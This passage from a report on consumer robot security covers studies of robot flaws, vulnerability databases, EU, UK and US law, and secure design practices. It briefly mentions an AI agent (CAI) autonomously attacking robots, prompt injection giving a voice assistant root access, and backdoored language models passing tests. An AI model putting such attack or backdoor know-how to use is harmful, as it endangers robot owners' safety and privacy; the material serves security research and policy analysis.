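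Another exemption allows security research, including work to correct flaws. It could cover someone who examines a robot's firmware for weaknesses, but not an owner who just wants more features. In 2024 the Copyright Office rejected a separate exemption for research on AI systems (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). Researchers who want to bypass a lock to study a robot's language model therefore have to qualify under the general security research exemption.

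These exemptions cover breaking a lock, but they do not lift Section 1201's separate restriction on distributing tools for doing so. An owner may therefore have the right to repair a vacuum but no lawful source for the program needed to do it, unless they can write it themselves.

NTIA (2024) told the Copyright Office that it was "deeply concerned" about companies using such locks for purposes far beyond copyright. Its examples included manufacturers that hinder independent repair and software companies that resist research into flaws. The locks on the G1 Air and the Go1 raise a similar concern, because they seem meant more to sell expensive editions than to prevent software copying.

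The current exemptions last until 28 October 2027. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the Copyright Office plans to renew all of them for another three years except the one for repairing medical devices, which the manufacturer Philips and an industry group objected to. Owners who repair household robots will therefore probably keep their protection until October 2030.

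Robot owners could also ask for their own exemption. Owners of 3D printers already have one, which lets them break a lock to use another company's printing materials. Weinberg (2026), who filed the request to renew it, reports in *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked (2026)* that nobody opposed it this year. But proposals for new exemptions were due on 24 August 2026, so a robot exemption not requested by then will probably have to wait until 2030.

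## How common these faults are

Every robot described so far was written about because it had a serious flaw. Robots with good security rarely make the news, so these cases can't show how common the same faults are among consumer robots. Measuring that would require choosing the robots before knowing their flaws, testing them all in the same way and publishing all the results. A South Korean test of six robot vacuums came closest to this. The other evidence covers more kinds of robots, but less evenly.

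### The same mistakes in 2017 and 2026

IOActive (2017), a security-testing company in Seattle, spent six months examining the apps, operating systems and firmware of home, business and industrial robots. *Hacking Robots Before Skynet* (Cerrudo and Apa, 2017) reported nearly 50 vulnerabilities in technology from six companies. The robots included SoftBank's humanoids NAO and Pepper, UBTECH's Alpha robots and several factory machines.

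Most of the robots did not properly check whether someone was allowed to install apps on them or update their operating systems. Some important services required no username or password, and owners could not change some of the default passwords. Most of the robots also sent information unencrypted or with weak encryption.

Cerrudo and Apa thought this was partly because many robots began as research projects with few or no protections, and companies then sold them without adding any. Unitree's robot dogs may be a later example, since their internal messaging still accepts commands without authentication.

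Cerrudo and Apa did not have all of the robots, so they mostly tested the software. They wrote that this was not a deep audit. A deeper one would probably have found more flaws. They also wrote that lacking some of the robots did not affect their results, but some flaws that look serious in a firmware file might be harder to exploit on a real robot.

*Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018) mentions a 2008 study in which Denning and colleagues found several vulnerabilities in three household robots.

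Some of these faults are easy to fix. A laboratory working with the British consumer group Which? found that every Ebo Air, a small companion robot, had the same administrator password. An attacker on the home Wi-Fi could use the password to move the robot and watch through its camera. The Which? article *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed* reports that the maker removed the login service, which it was not using.

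Lucas Apa returned to the subject in April 2026 in IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents*. He compares the 2017 results with a new study of three consumer robots and concludes that "the vulnerability classes are identical".

This doesn't show that robots in general are as insecure as they were in 2017. The two studies have no maker in common, and the first included factory robots. Apa also worked on both studies, and IOActive sells security tests. But three more companies had made mistakes that IOActive had publicly described nine years earlier, so the warnings had not reached everyone who needed them.

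Apa goes too far in writing that none of the three robots had any of the basic protections that IOActive recommended in 2017. Two of the makers had tried to authenticate people but had done it badly. One maker's message broker required a password that was the same for every robot, and the other's server required a login for only some requests.

### A mower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner

The new study came from Alias Robotics and IOActive in March 2026. Olivier Laflamme, who later published UniBLEed, co-wrote it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the Hookii Neomow, a robot mower; the Hypershell X, a motorised frame worn to make walking easier; and the HOBOT S7 Pro, a window cleaner that holds itself to glass by suction.

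The researchers used CAI, a free tool from Alias Robotics in which a language model plans and runs security tests. They gave it only the name of each product. It then looked for ways to connect to the robot, tried them, and built working attacks where it could. People guided the work and stepped in when a test reached a company's servers.

The study lists 38 flaws:

| Robot | Critical | High | Medium or low | Main dangers |
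|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii mower | 4 | 4 | 1 | Root access, and commands to other people's mowers |
| Hypershell exoskeleton | 9 | 3 | 0 | Motor commands from strangers nearby; leaked customer data |
| HOBOT window cleaner | 3 | 7 | 7 | Movement commands from strangers nearby; altered firmware |
| Total | 16 | 14 | 8 | |

Any device on the same network as the mower could get root access to it through a debugging service. CAI used that access to find a login that every mower used for Hookii's message broker. The broker's administration page still had its default password and listed 267 connected mowers. The researchers confirmed that they could send commands to any of them.

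They do not describe driving a stranger's mower, so the evidence is similar to that for the DJI Romo, where one person could reach a whole fleet but showed control of very few robots. The true number of Hookii mowers is probably well above 267, because the test mower's logs date from late December, when many owners in the Northern Hemisphere would have put their mowers away for the winter.

The exoskeleton accepted a Bluetooth connection from any device in range and did not check who was sending commands. Its app contains 177 commands, including some that control the motors. A stranger who changed the motor settings while the wearer was walking downhill could make the wearer fall. But the researchers found the commands by reading the app's code, and they don't describe testing the motors with a person wearing the exoskeleton. They also suspected a programming error that could reverse a motor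 setting, but did not confirm it.

They tested the window cleaner more directly, and it obeyed 16 commands without authentication, including ones to move, spray water and restore the factory settings. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that an attacker could switch off the suction while the robot was on a window, which would endanger anyone below if its safety rope was missing or loose. They do not report trying this on a window.

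IOActive describes these dangers more confidently than the study does. It presents the suction attack as an established fact and says strangers could control the exoskeleton from up to 70 metres away. In the study, 70 metres is the datasheet's maximum range for the window cleaner's radio. It wasn't measured, and it doesn't refer to the exoskeleton.

### How solid the 38 flaws are

Four of the 38 flaws are doubtful. The researchers found two of the exoskeleton flaws only by reading code and did not build a working attack for either. They saw a data leak at HOBOT's cloud supplier once and could not reproduce it. They did not check the window cleaner's debugging port, but listed it as "likely unlocked" because that is the chip's default setting.

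The total also depends on how the researchers divided the problems. The mower has one entry for sending messages unencrypted and another for the personal data in those messages. Two of the window cleaner's entries concern privacy law and have no severity score. Another of its entries is that HOBOT did not scramble its app's code, which makes an attacker's work easier but does not give access to the robot. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say only that most of the 38 would qualify for separate entries in CVE, the international catalogue of known flaws.

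The number of critical flaws is even less reliable, because the authors rated severity themselves and seem to have rated some flaws too high. They gave 9.8 out of 10 to the exoskeleton's open Bluetooth connection and to the window cleaner's open Bluetooth update service. On the scale they used, an attack that works only from nearby cannot score above 9.6. These two flaws would probably get 8.8 if scored as nearby attacks, which is "high" instead of "critical". The authors also gave 9.9 to a leaked database password that they had not tried.

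Removing every doubtful entry would not change the main result, which is that all three makers had failed at authentication. The list would still include root access to the mower without a password, one broker login for the whole fleet, and two machines that take commands from any phone nearby.

Three robots are too few to represent the market, as the researchers acknowledge. They did not pick the robots at random, and they do not explain why they chose these three. Even with a random sample, finding faults in all three would be compatible with as few as about 37% of consumer robots having such faults.

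### How much AI speeds up the testing

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that these robots were protected mainly because few people knew how to attack them, and that AI has removed this protection. They write that finding the 38 flaws would once have taken months.

The change appears smaller in their own figures. They put the total time with CAI at about seven hours and estimate that experts would have needed 33. That would make CAI almost five times as fast, which is useful, but 33 hours is less than a week. A separate human team also tested the exoskeleton and got similar results in about five hours.

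Neither total comes from a controlled measurement. The seven hours are approximate and cover only active analysis, and the 33 hours are an estimate. A fair comparison would measure how long several teams, some with the tool and some without, took to find the same flaws in the same robots. Alias Robotics develops CAI and also sells a defensive product for robots, so it benefits if people believe that AI attacks are fast and that older defences can't keep up.

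The study also can't show that a beginner could do this, because experienced robot hackers supervised the tool. Azdoufal's work on the Romo is better evidence that an outsider can do it, although he was a software engineer.

The study also doesn't show how many flaws CAI missed, or how many false alarms people had to discard. Researchers can measure how many flaws a tool misses by testing it on software whose flaws they already know. Anthropic did this with its Claude models, as Modern Robotics & A.I. reported in December 2026. When researchers gave Claude the code without hints, it found 11 of 21 known bugs. The test used ordinary software and a difficult type of bug, so the figure doesn't apply to robots, but it shows why a short list of flaws from an AI tool doesn't mean a product is safe.

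Still, testing is clearly getting cheaper. The mower test took place around the end of 2025, and AI models have improved a good deal since then. Cheaper testing will increase the number of known flaws even if the robots get no worse, so a jump in the count next year could simply mean that more people or AI agents were looking.

Cheaper testing could eventually show how common the faults are. At the study's pace of three robots in seven hours, one agent could test 50 models in about 117 hours. Somebody would still have to buy the robots, check the findings and keep the agent away from other people's data. In the exoskeleton test, the researchers used a leaked password to download 20 messages from Hypershell's support mailbox, more than they needed to show that the password worked.

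The makers may be a bigger obstacle. The researchers tried to contact all three. Hypershell answered that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions", and the study mentions no reply from the other two. According to IOActive, four of six companies responded in 2017, but two of them promised fixes they never delivered, and one flaw took more than a year to patch.

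Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues link the problem to East Asian manufacturers because all three robots in their sample came from China or Taiwan. The sample can't support that link, since it included no robots from anywhere else. SharkNinja, an American company, took more than four months to fix its cloud.

### A database of 1,134 flaws

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON conference, launched an open database of published flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. The security company VicOne helped build it, and researchers from VicOne's robotics laboratory organise the Robotic Hacking Village, which teaches people to think about robots as hackers do. Like Alias Robotics and IOActive, VicOne has a commercial interest in the subject.

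The group's first analysis uses data up to 16 November. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that attackers could exploit 897 of the 1,134 flaws it assessed (79%) over a network or from nearby. Only eight required touching the hardware. The remaining 229 presumably need some other kind of access, such as a program already running on the device.

Most of the records behind these figures concern drones and AI software, and the other 255 are specific to robots. The pattern is similar for the robot records, where attackers could exploit the faults in 167 of them (65%) over a network without logging in or needing the user to do anything. The database isn't limited to consumer robots, so the share for home robots could be higher or lower.

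The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 robot flaws (50%), compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. The other 128 robot flaws are not necessarily still open. A maker can fix a fault on its own servers without telling anyone, or release an update that nobody outside the company has tested, as Unitree did with version 1.5.5.0 of its G1 EDU software. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can see the fixes. That makes them easier to confirm, which probably explains part of the gap.

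The group also judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect people's physical safety. It stresses that this is its own analysis, not a count of proven attacks.

Before the group collected such flaws, Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* had announced a list of robot vulnerabilities and weaknesses. The list relied on community contributions, so its coverage depended on who took part.

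### Why known flaws are not a random sample

A database of published flaws records only what researchers chose to examine, managed to break and decided to publish, and each of these steps biases estimates of how common the flaws are.

Affordable robots such as Unitree's attract more researchers, and once somebody finds a flaw in one, others examine the same maker's products. Companies that pay for reports of flaws or publish their own fixes also have more flaws on record.

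Researchers then have more reason to publish a dramatic result, and they rarely publish failed attempts to break into a robot. An attack that works over the internet without a password makes a better conference talk than one that takes hours and requires opening the robot. So although 65% of known robot flaws need no login, the share among all existing flaws may be much lower.

Some real flaws never enter the catalogues. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues decided not to request CVE numbers for the 38 flaws they describe, because they think the system does little to get products fixed. A count based on CVE numbers will miss all 38. The decision is questionable, since owners can at least learn from an entry which versions to avoid, as they could from the entries for Yarbo's app.

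A count of flaws is also a poor measure of how many people are at risk. The overly broad permissions in Shark's cloud were one flaw that affected a huge number of vacuums, while the 17 entries for the HOBOT cleaner all concern one model.

The number of attacks is even harder to estimate, and it can't be inferred from the count of 1,134 flaws. The Ecovacs hijackings are the clearest case of strangers using such access to harass people at home. Nobody knows how many intrusions have gone unnoticed, so the small number of known attacks doesn't prove that attacks are rare.

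### Six vacuums, one test

South Korea's consumer agency avoided several of these problems by giving the same test to six robot vacuums sold there. It worked with the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) and announced the results on 2 September 2025. The 40 items they checked covered the phone app, the maker's policies on updates and privacy, and the vacuum's hardware, network and firmware, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Some Robot Vacuum Cleaners Pose Privacy Invasion and Personal Information Leakage Risks*.

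All six had weak firmware settings, which could expose how the device works inside. The other problems varied a great deal:

| Vacuum | Other problems that news reports attribute to it |
|---|---|
| Samsung Bespoke AI Steam | None |
| LG CodeZero R9 | None |
| Roborock S9 MaxV Ultra | None |
| Narwal Freo Z Ultra | Poor user authentication in the app |
| Ecovacs Deebot X8 Pro Omni | Poor user authentication in the app; weak hardware protection |
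| Dreame X50 Ultra | Outsiders could watch the live camera and open stored photos; possible leak of names and contact details; weak hardware protection |

The Dreame flaw was the most alarming. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Security flaws found in Ecovacs, Dreame robot vacuums* lists it separately from the authentication failures at Narwal and Ecovacs, while The Asia Business Daily says all three makers authenticated users poorly. Either way, half of the vacuums had seriously weak access controls.

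Roborock's result is less clear. The agencies gave high overall ratings only to Samsung and LG. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Top tier’ security?* (2025) attributes forced camera activation, malware transmission and exposed passwords to "the Chinese brands", without specifying which brand had which problem. The reports from September do not link any specific app flaw to Roborock, so it probably ranked in the middle.

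Samsung and LG did well because they controlled access permissions properly, protected the devices against tampering, and had sound rules for passwords and updates. Their results show that a robot vacuum can have an app and a cloud service without the faults found in the other makers' products. The results are also evidence against blaming East Asian manufacturers as a group.

Differences in the standards the makers had prepared for may explain part of the gap in the ranking, though they don't excuse a camera that strangers can open. Samsung's vacuum was already the only one in the country with KISA's highest security certificate for connected devices, and KISA helped run the test, so Samsung had prepared for an examiner with similar standards. The Chinese makers had advertised that they met a European standard, but an official at a certification body told Korea JoongAng Daily that the Korean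 test was stricter.

Six models are also a small sample. If half fail, the share of all robot vacuums that would fail could be from about 12% to 88%. The agencies thought abuse was unlikely in normal use, though a skilled hacker could manage it.

In response to the test, all six companies submitted plans for improvement, and KISA said that the makers had since fixed the vulnerabilities. But when Dennis Giese later reported a flaw in the encryption of Dreame's app to CISA, Dreame did not answer CISA's questions, according to Malwarebytes. Companies may find it harder to ignore a consumer agency that can publish a poor rating in a country where they sell their vacuums.

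A vacuum can still have serious flaws after such a test. In January 2026, four months after the results came out, Ecovacs fixed the command-injection flaw in the Wi-Fi setup of the Deebot X8 Pro Omni, the same model the Koreans had examined.

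## What the law requires of robot makers

The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require almost all connected products sold in the European Union to meet security requirements from 11 December 2027. It covers hardware and software that people can be expected to connect to a device or network, so it applies to a window-cleaning robot with only Bluetooth as well as to a humanoid. Importers must check that a product complies before they sell it, so a maker in Shenzhen cannot easily avoid the Act by having no office in Europe.

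The Act also covers a maker's servers if the product needs them for one of its functions. One example in the Act is a cloud service that lets people control smart home devices remotely, so DJI's message broker would count as part of the Romo. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a draft from March, also treats an app as part of the product if people need it to control the device. Without this broad definition, the Act would not cover the flaws at DJI, Shark and Ecovacs, which were mostly in the cloud or the app.

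### One duty now, the rest in 2027

As of December 2026, the Act requires makers only to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, and to warn the affected users. These duties began on 11 September. The duties on design, updates and handling of reported flaws start on 11 December 2027.

That date applies to each robot, not to each model. A vacuum that its maker first supplies to the EU market on 10 December 2027 is exempt from the design duties unless someone substantially modifies it after the deadline. An identical vacuum supplied two days later must meet them.

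The Act therefore won't fix the robots people already own. Unitree has said only new hardware can fix the G1's radio remote, and owners of today's G1 can't use the Act to demand it. But from December 2027 a maker may not put a product on the EU market with a known exploitable vulnerability, so Unitree would have to fix the remote before supplying more G1s there.

### Duties that affect reprogramming interfaces

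The Act describes the results makers must achieve but mostly lets them choose the methods. No court has yet applied it to a robot, so the examples in this table are an interpretation.

| What the maker must do | A fault it would probably cover |
|---|---|
| Choose secure default settings and let users reset the product | Yarbo's shared root password |
| Protect against unauthorised access and report possible cases of it | DJI's missing ownership check |
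| Protect commands, programs and settings from changes the user has not authorised | Unitree's update files, which outsiders can alter |
| Limit the ways in, including external interfaces | The unused login service on the Ebo Air |
| Record access and changes, unless the user opts out | An intruder silently using a vacuum's camera |
| Let users permanently remove their data and settings | A Wi-Fi password left on a Shark vacuum |

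The Act requires makers to protect programs from changes "not authorised by the user", rather than changes the maker hasn't authorised. An owner who installs Valetudo has authorised the change, so the Act does not require Dreame or Roborock to prevent it or to help with it. A maker can comply by having its robots accept only firmware it has signed, which is probably the cheapest way.

The same wording could cause trouble for makers who change robots remotely. If a company disabled a vacuum because its owner had blocked data collection, as Harishankar suspected, the owner could argue that nobody had authorised the change. The company might reply that the owner had accepted its terms of use, but the Act doesn't settle whether that counts as authorisation.

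Makers also have some freedom to decide which duties apply. Each must assess its product's risks and explain in writing why it considers any duty irrelevant. The Commission's final guidance of July 2026 limits this freedom. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, makers may not base the acceptable level of risk on their own costs or commercial strategy. If they can't reduce a risk enough, they may have to change the design or remove a function. The guidance isn't binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

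Technical standards would make the duties more concrete. If a maker follows an officially recognised standard, its product is presumed to comply. But as of 27 July 2026 the EU had not recognised any standard for this purpose, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law.

Most makers will be able to assess their own products, but the Act has a stricter procedure for some categories, including security cameras and internet-connected toys that talk or film. The category depends on a product's core function, so having a camera doesn't automatically put a vacuum under the stricter procedure. A talking toy robot could face a tougher assessment than a 90-kilogram mower with blades, which isn't in any of the stricter categories. This is an odd result for physical safety, although the mower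 has to meet separate rules on machinery.

No rule specifically covers prompt injection, but the general duties include reducing the impact of an incident, which would make it hard to defend giving a voice assistant root access, as on the G1. Makers must also take care that components from other companies, including free ones, don't compromise their products. This duty should cover a language model with a planted trigger, but the tampered models in the Binghamton experiments passed ordinary tests, so even a careful maker might miss one.

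### Updates and reported flaws

A maker must handle flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Buyers must be able to see the month and year when this support ends. Security updates must be free and install automatically by default, though users can turn automatic installation off. Where technically feasible, the maker must also supply security fixes separately from new features, so that an owner can fix a known flaw without accepting an unwanted app redesign or camera function.

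Researchers should also find it easier to report flaws. A maker will need a contact address and a policy for handling reports, and it must publish information about flaws once it has fixed them. A maker would not comply if researchers had to reach it through LinkedIn and sales addresses, as Finisterre did with Unitree, or if it was not pursuing outside reports at all, as Hypershell said of itself.

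The Act is less specific about the deadline for repairs. It requires makers to fix flaws "without delay", in relation to the risk, but sets no number of days. SharkNinja's four months would be hard to justify for such a serious flaw, but a regulator would have to argue that this was too long.

The maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies only to companies with a turnover above €600 million. A fine of €15 million could bankrupt a small robot maker, but regulators must consider a company's size when they set the amount.

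### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

A maker that learns of an exploited flaw must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available or, for a severe incident, within a month of the fuller notice. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, these reports go to a national computer security team and, except in rare cases, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

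This duty covers robots sold years ago. It also continues after support ends, according to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm that has summarised the guidance. But a maker that knew before 11 September 2026 that attackers were exploiting a flaw doesn't have to report it.

Most of the discoveries described above would not have triggered the 24-hour reporting deadline. Under the Act, a flaw is actively exploited only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it without the owner's permission. Makris had Petach's permission to drive his Yarbo, and tokay0 attacked only vacuums that tokay0 owned. Azdoufal did reach strangers' vacuums, but it would be hard to call him malicious. A maker can therefore know about a very dangerous flaw and have no duty to report it to the authorities until someone abuses it.

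Ecovacs would probably have had to report the hijackings if the reporting rules in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act had applied at the time. The company blamed reused passwords, which are not a flaw in the product, but makers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's ability to protect sensitive data or functions. Strangers watching a family through a vacuum's camera should meet that test. The attacks took place in the United States, but the Act doesn't exempt attacks outside the EU if the product is also sold there. Ecovacs would also have had to tell affected owners how to protect themselves. Swenson, one of those owners, says nobody told him about the PIN flaw.

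Enforcement looks weak for now. The Act's provisions on fines and market surveillance don't start until December 2027, so a maker that fails to report an exploited flaw before then seems to face no fine under the Act. It may also be hard to prove that a report was late. The reporting platform that opened on 11 September does not record when a maker became aware of an exploited flaw, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, so the evidence has to come from the maker's own records.

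### Hobbyists, free software and resale

A substantial modification is a change after sale that affects whether a product meets the security requirements, or that changes its intended purpose. Installing Valetudo probably qualifies, because it replaces the maker's cloud connection and ends automatic updates.

Someone who unlocks a robot vacuum and keeps it does not become its manufacturer under the European Union's text. A private person who substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer only if they also make it available on the market, meaning supply it in the course of a commercial activity. Selling that one vacuum to a neighbour probably isn't commercial. Orrick omits this condition when it writes that the person who carries out a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer.

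A shop that buys used vacuums, installs Valetudo and resells them takes on a manufacturer's duties for whatever it changed, or for the whole vacuum if the change affects the security of the whole. Changing software with root access could easily do that. The shop might then have to handle flaws in Dreame's or Roborock's code for years, without access to the source. For robots first sold before December 2027, Orrick reports that the guidance does not require a modifier to bring the entire product up to standard. Ordinary repair and refurbishment do not usually count as substantial modification if the purpose, functions and level of risk stay the same, so a shop that fits a new battery and erases the last owner's data should not take on a manufacturer's duties.

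Developers of independent software are mostly outside the Act as long as they give it away. The Act applies to free and open-source software only when someone supplies it commercially, and publishing code in a public repository does not count as commercial supply. Orrick reports that the guidance allows a donation link even if the money exceeds the project's costs, unless the donation is really a price for access. This is more generous than the Act's preamble, which mentions donations above costs as a possible sign of commercial activity.

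This should protect a project like Valetudo, which one person develops and which doesn't collect users' data. Someone who sold a paid edition of Valetudo, however, would be a manufacturer. Organisations that support free software intended for commercial use have lighter duties, which don't apply to individual developers. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) notes that these organisations must report exploited flaws to the extent that they are involved in development, but the Act exempts them from fines.

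Makers can also substantially modify their own robots. Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of an update that adds an interface reachable from outside that the maker had not foreseen in the original risk assessment. An update like Roborock's in 2020, which added live video and remote driving, might count as a substantial modification if a company released it after 2027. Makers would then have a reason to examine such features more carefully, or not to offer them on older robots.

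### Radio rules and the dispute over independent software

A robot with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth is also radio equipment. Since 1 August 2025, EU rules have required internet-connected radio equipment to avoid harming networks, to protect personal data and, if it handles money, to protect against fraud. These rules already apply to new robots, so makers' responsibility for security starts before 2027.

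The dispute concerns Article 3(3)(i) of the same Radio Equipment Directive. This provision would let the Commission require certain devices to accept software only after someone has shown that the device and the software comply together. The Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for users' control over software, has opposed it for years because it fears that makers would decide what people may install, and that volunteers could no longer keep old devices working with their own software.

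The argument for the provision is that software can control a radio's frequency and power, so altered software on a Wi-Fi device could interfere with other users of the spectrum, including weather radar. This is a real concern for software that controls the radio, but a weak reason to block a program like Valetudo, which doesn't need to change how a vacuum transmits. The directive's preamble warns against abusing such checks to keep out software from independent parties.

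Article 3(3)(i) has no effect until the Commission specifies which devices it covers, and the Commission had not done so by the end of 2025. The rules that started in August 2025 are based on other parts of the directive, and the Cyber Resilience Act does not bring Article 3(3)(i) into effect. A maker therefore overstates these rules if it claims they force it to block independent software, though it may still decide that a complete lock is the easiest way to prove that its updates are secure.

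### Machines that can hurt people

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, deals more directly with physical danger. Under its section on protection against corruption, connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard, and the machine must collect evidence of interference with software that matters for its safety. Another section requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

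An emergency stop that a stranger could release over the internet would be very hard to reconcile with these machinery rules. The rules should cover robot mowers and probably humanoids, but they likely exclude most robot vacuums as household appliances. A mower sold from December 2027 must comply with both the machinery rules and the Cyber Resilience Act. Meeting the Act's requirements may help a maker comply with the machinery rules, but the maker has to show that the two sets of requirements overlap.

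People who are injured may also be able to claim compensation under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They won't have to prove that the maker was negligent, only that a defect caused the harm, and a lack of security updates can make a product defective.

### Britain and the United States

Britain acted earlier but requires less. Since 29 April 2024, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has placed three main duties on makers of consumer connected devices. They must avoid universal default passwords, publish a way to report flaws, and state how long they will provide security updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Yarbo's shared root password would probably breach the password rule, but DJI's missing ownership check would not, because each customer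 had a separate login. A maker can comply with the update rule by announcing a very short support period.

The United States has no federal law that sets comparable security requirements for all consumer robots. The Federal Communications Commission approved a voluntary security label, the Cyber Trust Mark, in 2024. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers about security or treat them unfairly, but it usually does so after something has gone wrong. California has required "reasonable" security features since 2020. For devices with a login that works from outside the local network, a password counts as reasonable if it is unique to each device or if the user must set it before first use. Only government lawyers can enforce the California law, so the owner of a hijacked robot cannot sue under it.

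### An invented mower

Suppose a company sells a robot mower called the Clover in the EU. Every Clover has the same root password, and the company's engineers can log in over the internet at any time through an account that the manual doesn't mention. Which rules the company would breach depends on when it supplied each mower.

| When the Clover reached the EU market | Security rules on its design |
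|---|---|
| Before 1 August 2025 | None of those described here |
| 1 August 2025 to 19 January 2027 | Radio rules |
| 20 January to 10 December 2027 | Radio and machinery rules |
| From 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act and machinery rules |

A Clover sold today probably breaches the radio rules, because anyone who extracts the password from one mower could read other owners' personal data or use their mowers to attack networks. A Clover sold from 20 January 2027 would also breach the machinery rules if an intruder could start the blades. The last row leaves out the radio rules because the Cyber Resilience Act addresses the same issues and, according to its preamble, the Commission is expected to repeal or amend them.

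Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the shared password would breach the duties to provide secure default settings and protect against unauthorised access. The maintenance login would breach the duty to limit external interfaces, since it stays open when nobody needs a repair. Hiding the login would probably also breach the duty to tell users about foreseeable security risks. Giving each mower a separate password would solve only part of the problem, because the engineers could still change the software without asking the owner. The Act does not ban remote maintenance, so the company could keep a login that it disclosed, secured properly and opened only with the owner's permission.

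Since 11 September 2026, the company has had to file a report if it learns that criminals have used the login on a Clover of any age. If nobody has abused the login, the Cyber Resilience Act does not require the company to change the password on a Clover sold before December 2027.

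## Designs that allow customisation and limit takeover

The law mostly leaves makers to choose how they secure their robots. Boston Dynamics, the American company that makes the robot dog Spot, describes its choices in unusual detail in *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024). This is the company's own account, so it is evidence of what the company designed, not of how well the design resists attack. Spot also works mainly in factories and similar places, where customers often have an IT department to run it. But Spot is still a useful comparison with Unitree's robot dogs, because its owners can program it too.

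### A separate secret for each robot

If a maker gives every robot its own passwords and keys, someone who takes one apart and extracts them can use them only on that robot. Each Spot has its own Wi-Fi password and storage encryption key, and Boston Dynamics keeps no copy of the encryption key. Sabouri contrasts Spot's separate keys with the credentials shared across Unitree's fleet.

Suppose a maker has sold 10,000 robots, and each stored secret has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in a year. If every robot has a different secret, leaks expose one robot a year on average.

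If every robot stores the same secret, a leak from any one of them exposes the whole fleet. In a fleet of 10,000 where each robot independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. Since one leak exposes all 10,000 robots, the expected number exposed is about 6,300 a year.

The same calculation for other fleet sizes shows why a small company might not notice the problem:

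| Robots sold | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Average number exposed, separate secrets | Average number exposed, shared secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 95 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 | 6,300 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% | 10 | Almost 100,000 |

A start-up with 1,000 robots could easily use one password for several years without a leak. If it keeps the same design as it grows, a leak becomes almost certain.

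These figures probably understate the danger of a shared secret, because a determined customer may deliberately extract it by taking one robot apart. They can also overstate the safety of separate secrets. If the maker stores them all in one database, or works them out from serial numbers, a single mistake can expose every robot.

A separate secret also fails if the maker reveals it to other users. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the Hypershell exoskeleton had a "pairing secret", but the company's server would send any device's secret to any logged-in user who asked about that device.

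Giving each robot its own secrets inconveniences owners very little. The factory has to load different data onto each robot, and the owner needs a way to find the password. Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide* for an earlier software release says the default Wi-Fi details are inside the battery compartment, where a passer-by can't read them.

### Checking ownership on every command

Shark's vacuums had separate certificates, but strangers could still command them because the cloud did not check ownership.

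DJI's and Yarbo's servers did not check whether a user's credentials were valid for the particular robot being accessed. Spot makes this check on the robot itself, by issuing a token at login that works only on that robot. A home robot could use both a check on the server and a check on the robot, so that a mistake in the maker's cloud would not be enough to let someone hijack it.

The robot also has to reject old commands. The HOBOT window cleaner obeyed repeated copies of the same message, so an attacker could record a genuine command and replay it later. Spot's lease system helps with this, although its main purpose is to stop two programs from controlling the robot's legs at the same time. Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* explains that a program needs a numbered "lease" to move Spot. Only one program can hold the lease at a time, and Spot rejects commands that carry an older number.

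An ownership check can't detect an attacker who is using the owner's password, so the login must also resist guessing. Spot allows six login attempts per account per minute. A patient attacker could still try every four-digit PIN in about 28 hours, so Spot also requires passwords of at least 12 characters.

The check can also fail if the maker forgets to apply it to one of the robot's functions. Boston Dynamics lists the web functions that deliberately work without a login, such as the login page, and gives a reason for each. A tester can check the robot against that list.

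A robot that keeps its own list of authorised people is somewhat less convenient for its owner. Someone who loses their only authorised phone may have to go to the robot to add another, even if they can prove their identity to the maker.

### Changes that require touching the robot

Makers of robot vacuums already use physical presence checks for cameras. Android Central reported that the owner of a Roborock S6 MaxV must hold down all three buttons for several seconds to enable remote viewing, then set a code. While someone is watching, the vacuum keeps announcing aloud that remote viewing is on. Digital Trends describes a similar check on the Qrevo Curv, which requires a press of the power button and a lock pattern. Ecovacs' *How to use the Video Manager function correctly?* tells owners to hold down the robot's start button for three seconds.

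Requiring a button press on the robot to enable remote camera viewing stops a stranger who has stolen the password but isn't in the home. The Qrevo Curv and the Ecovacs robots require the press only the first time, so it protects people who never use the camera. Anyone who has already enabled the camera has to rely on the password and the code or pattern. Requiring a press every time would be safer, but owners could no longer use the camera to check on a pet while they are out.

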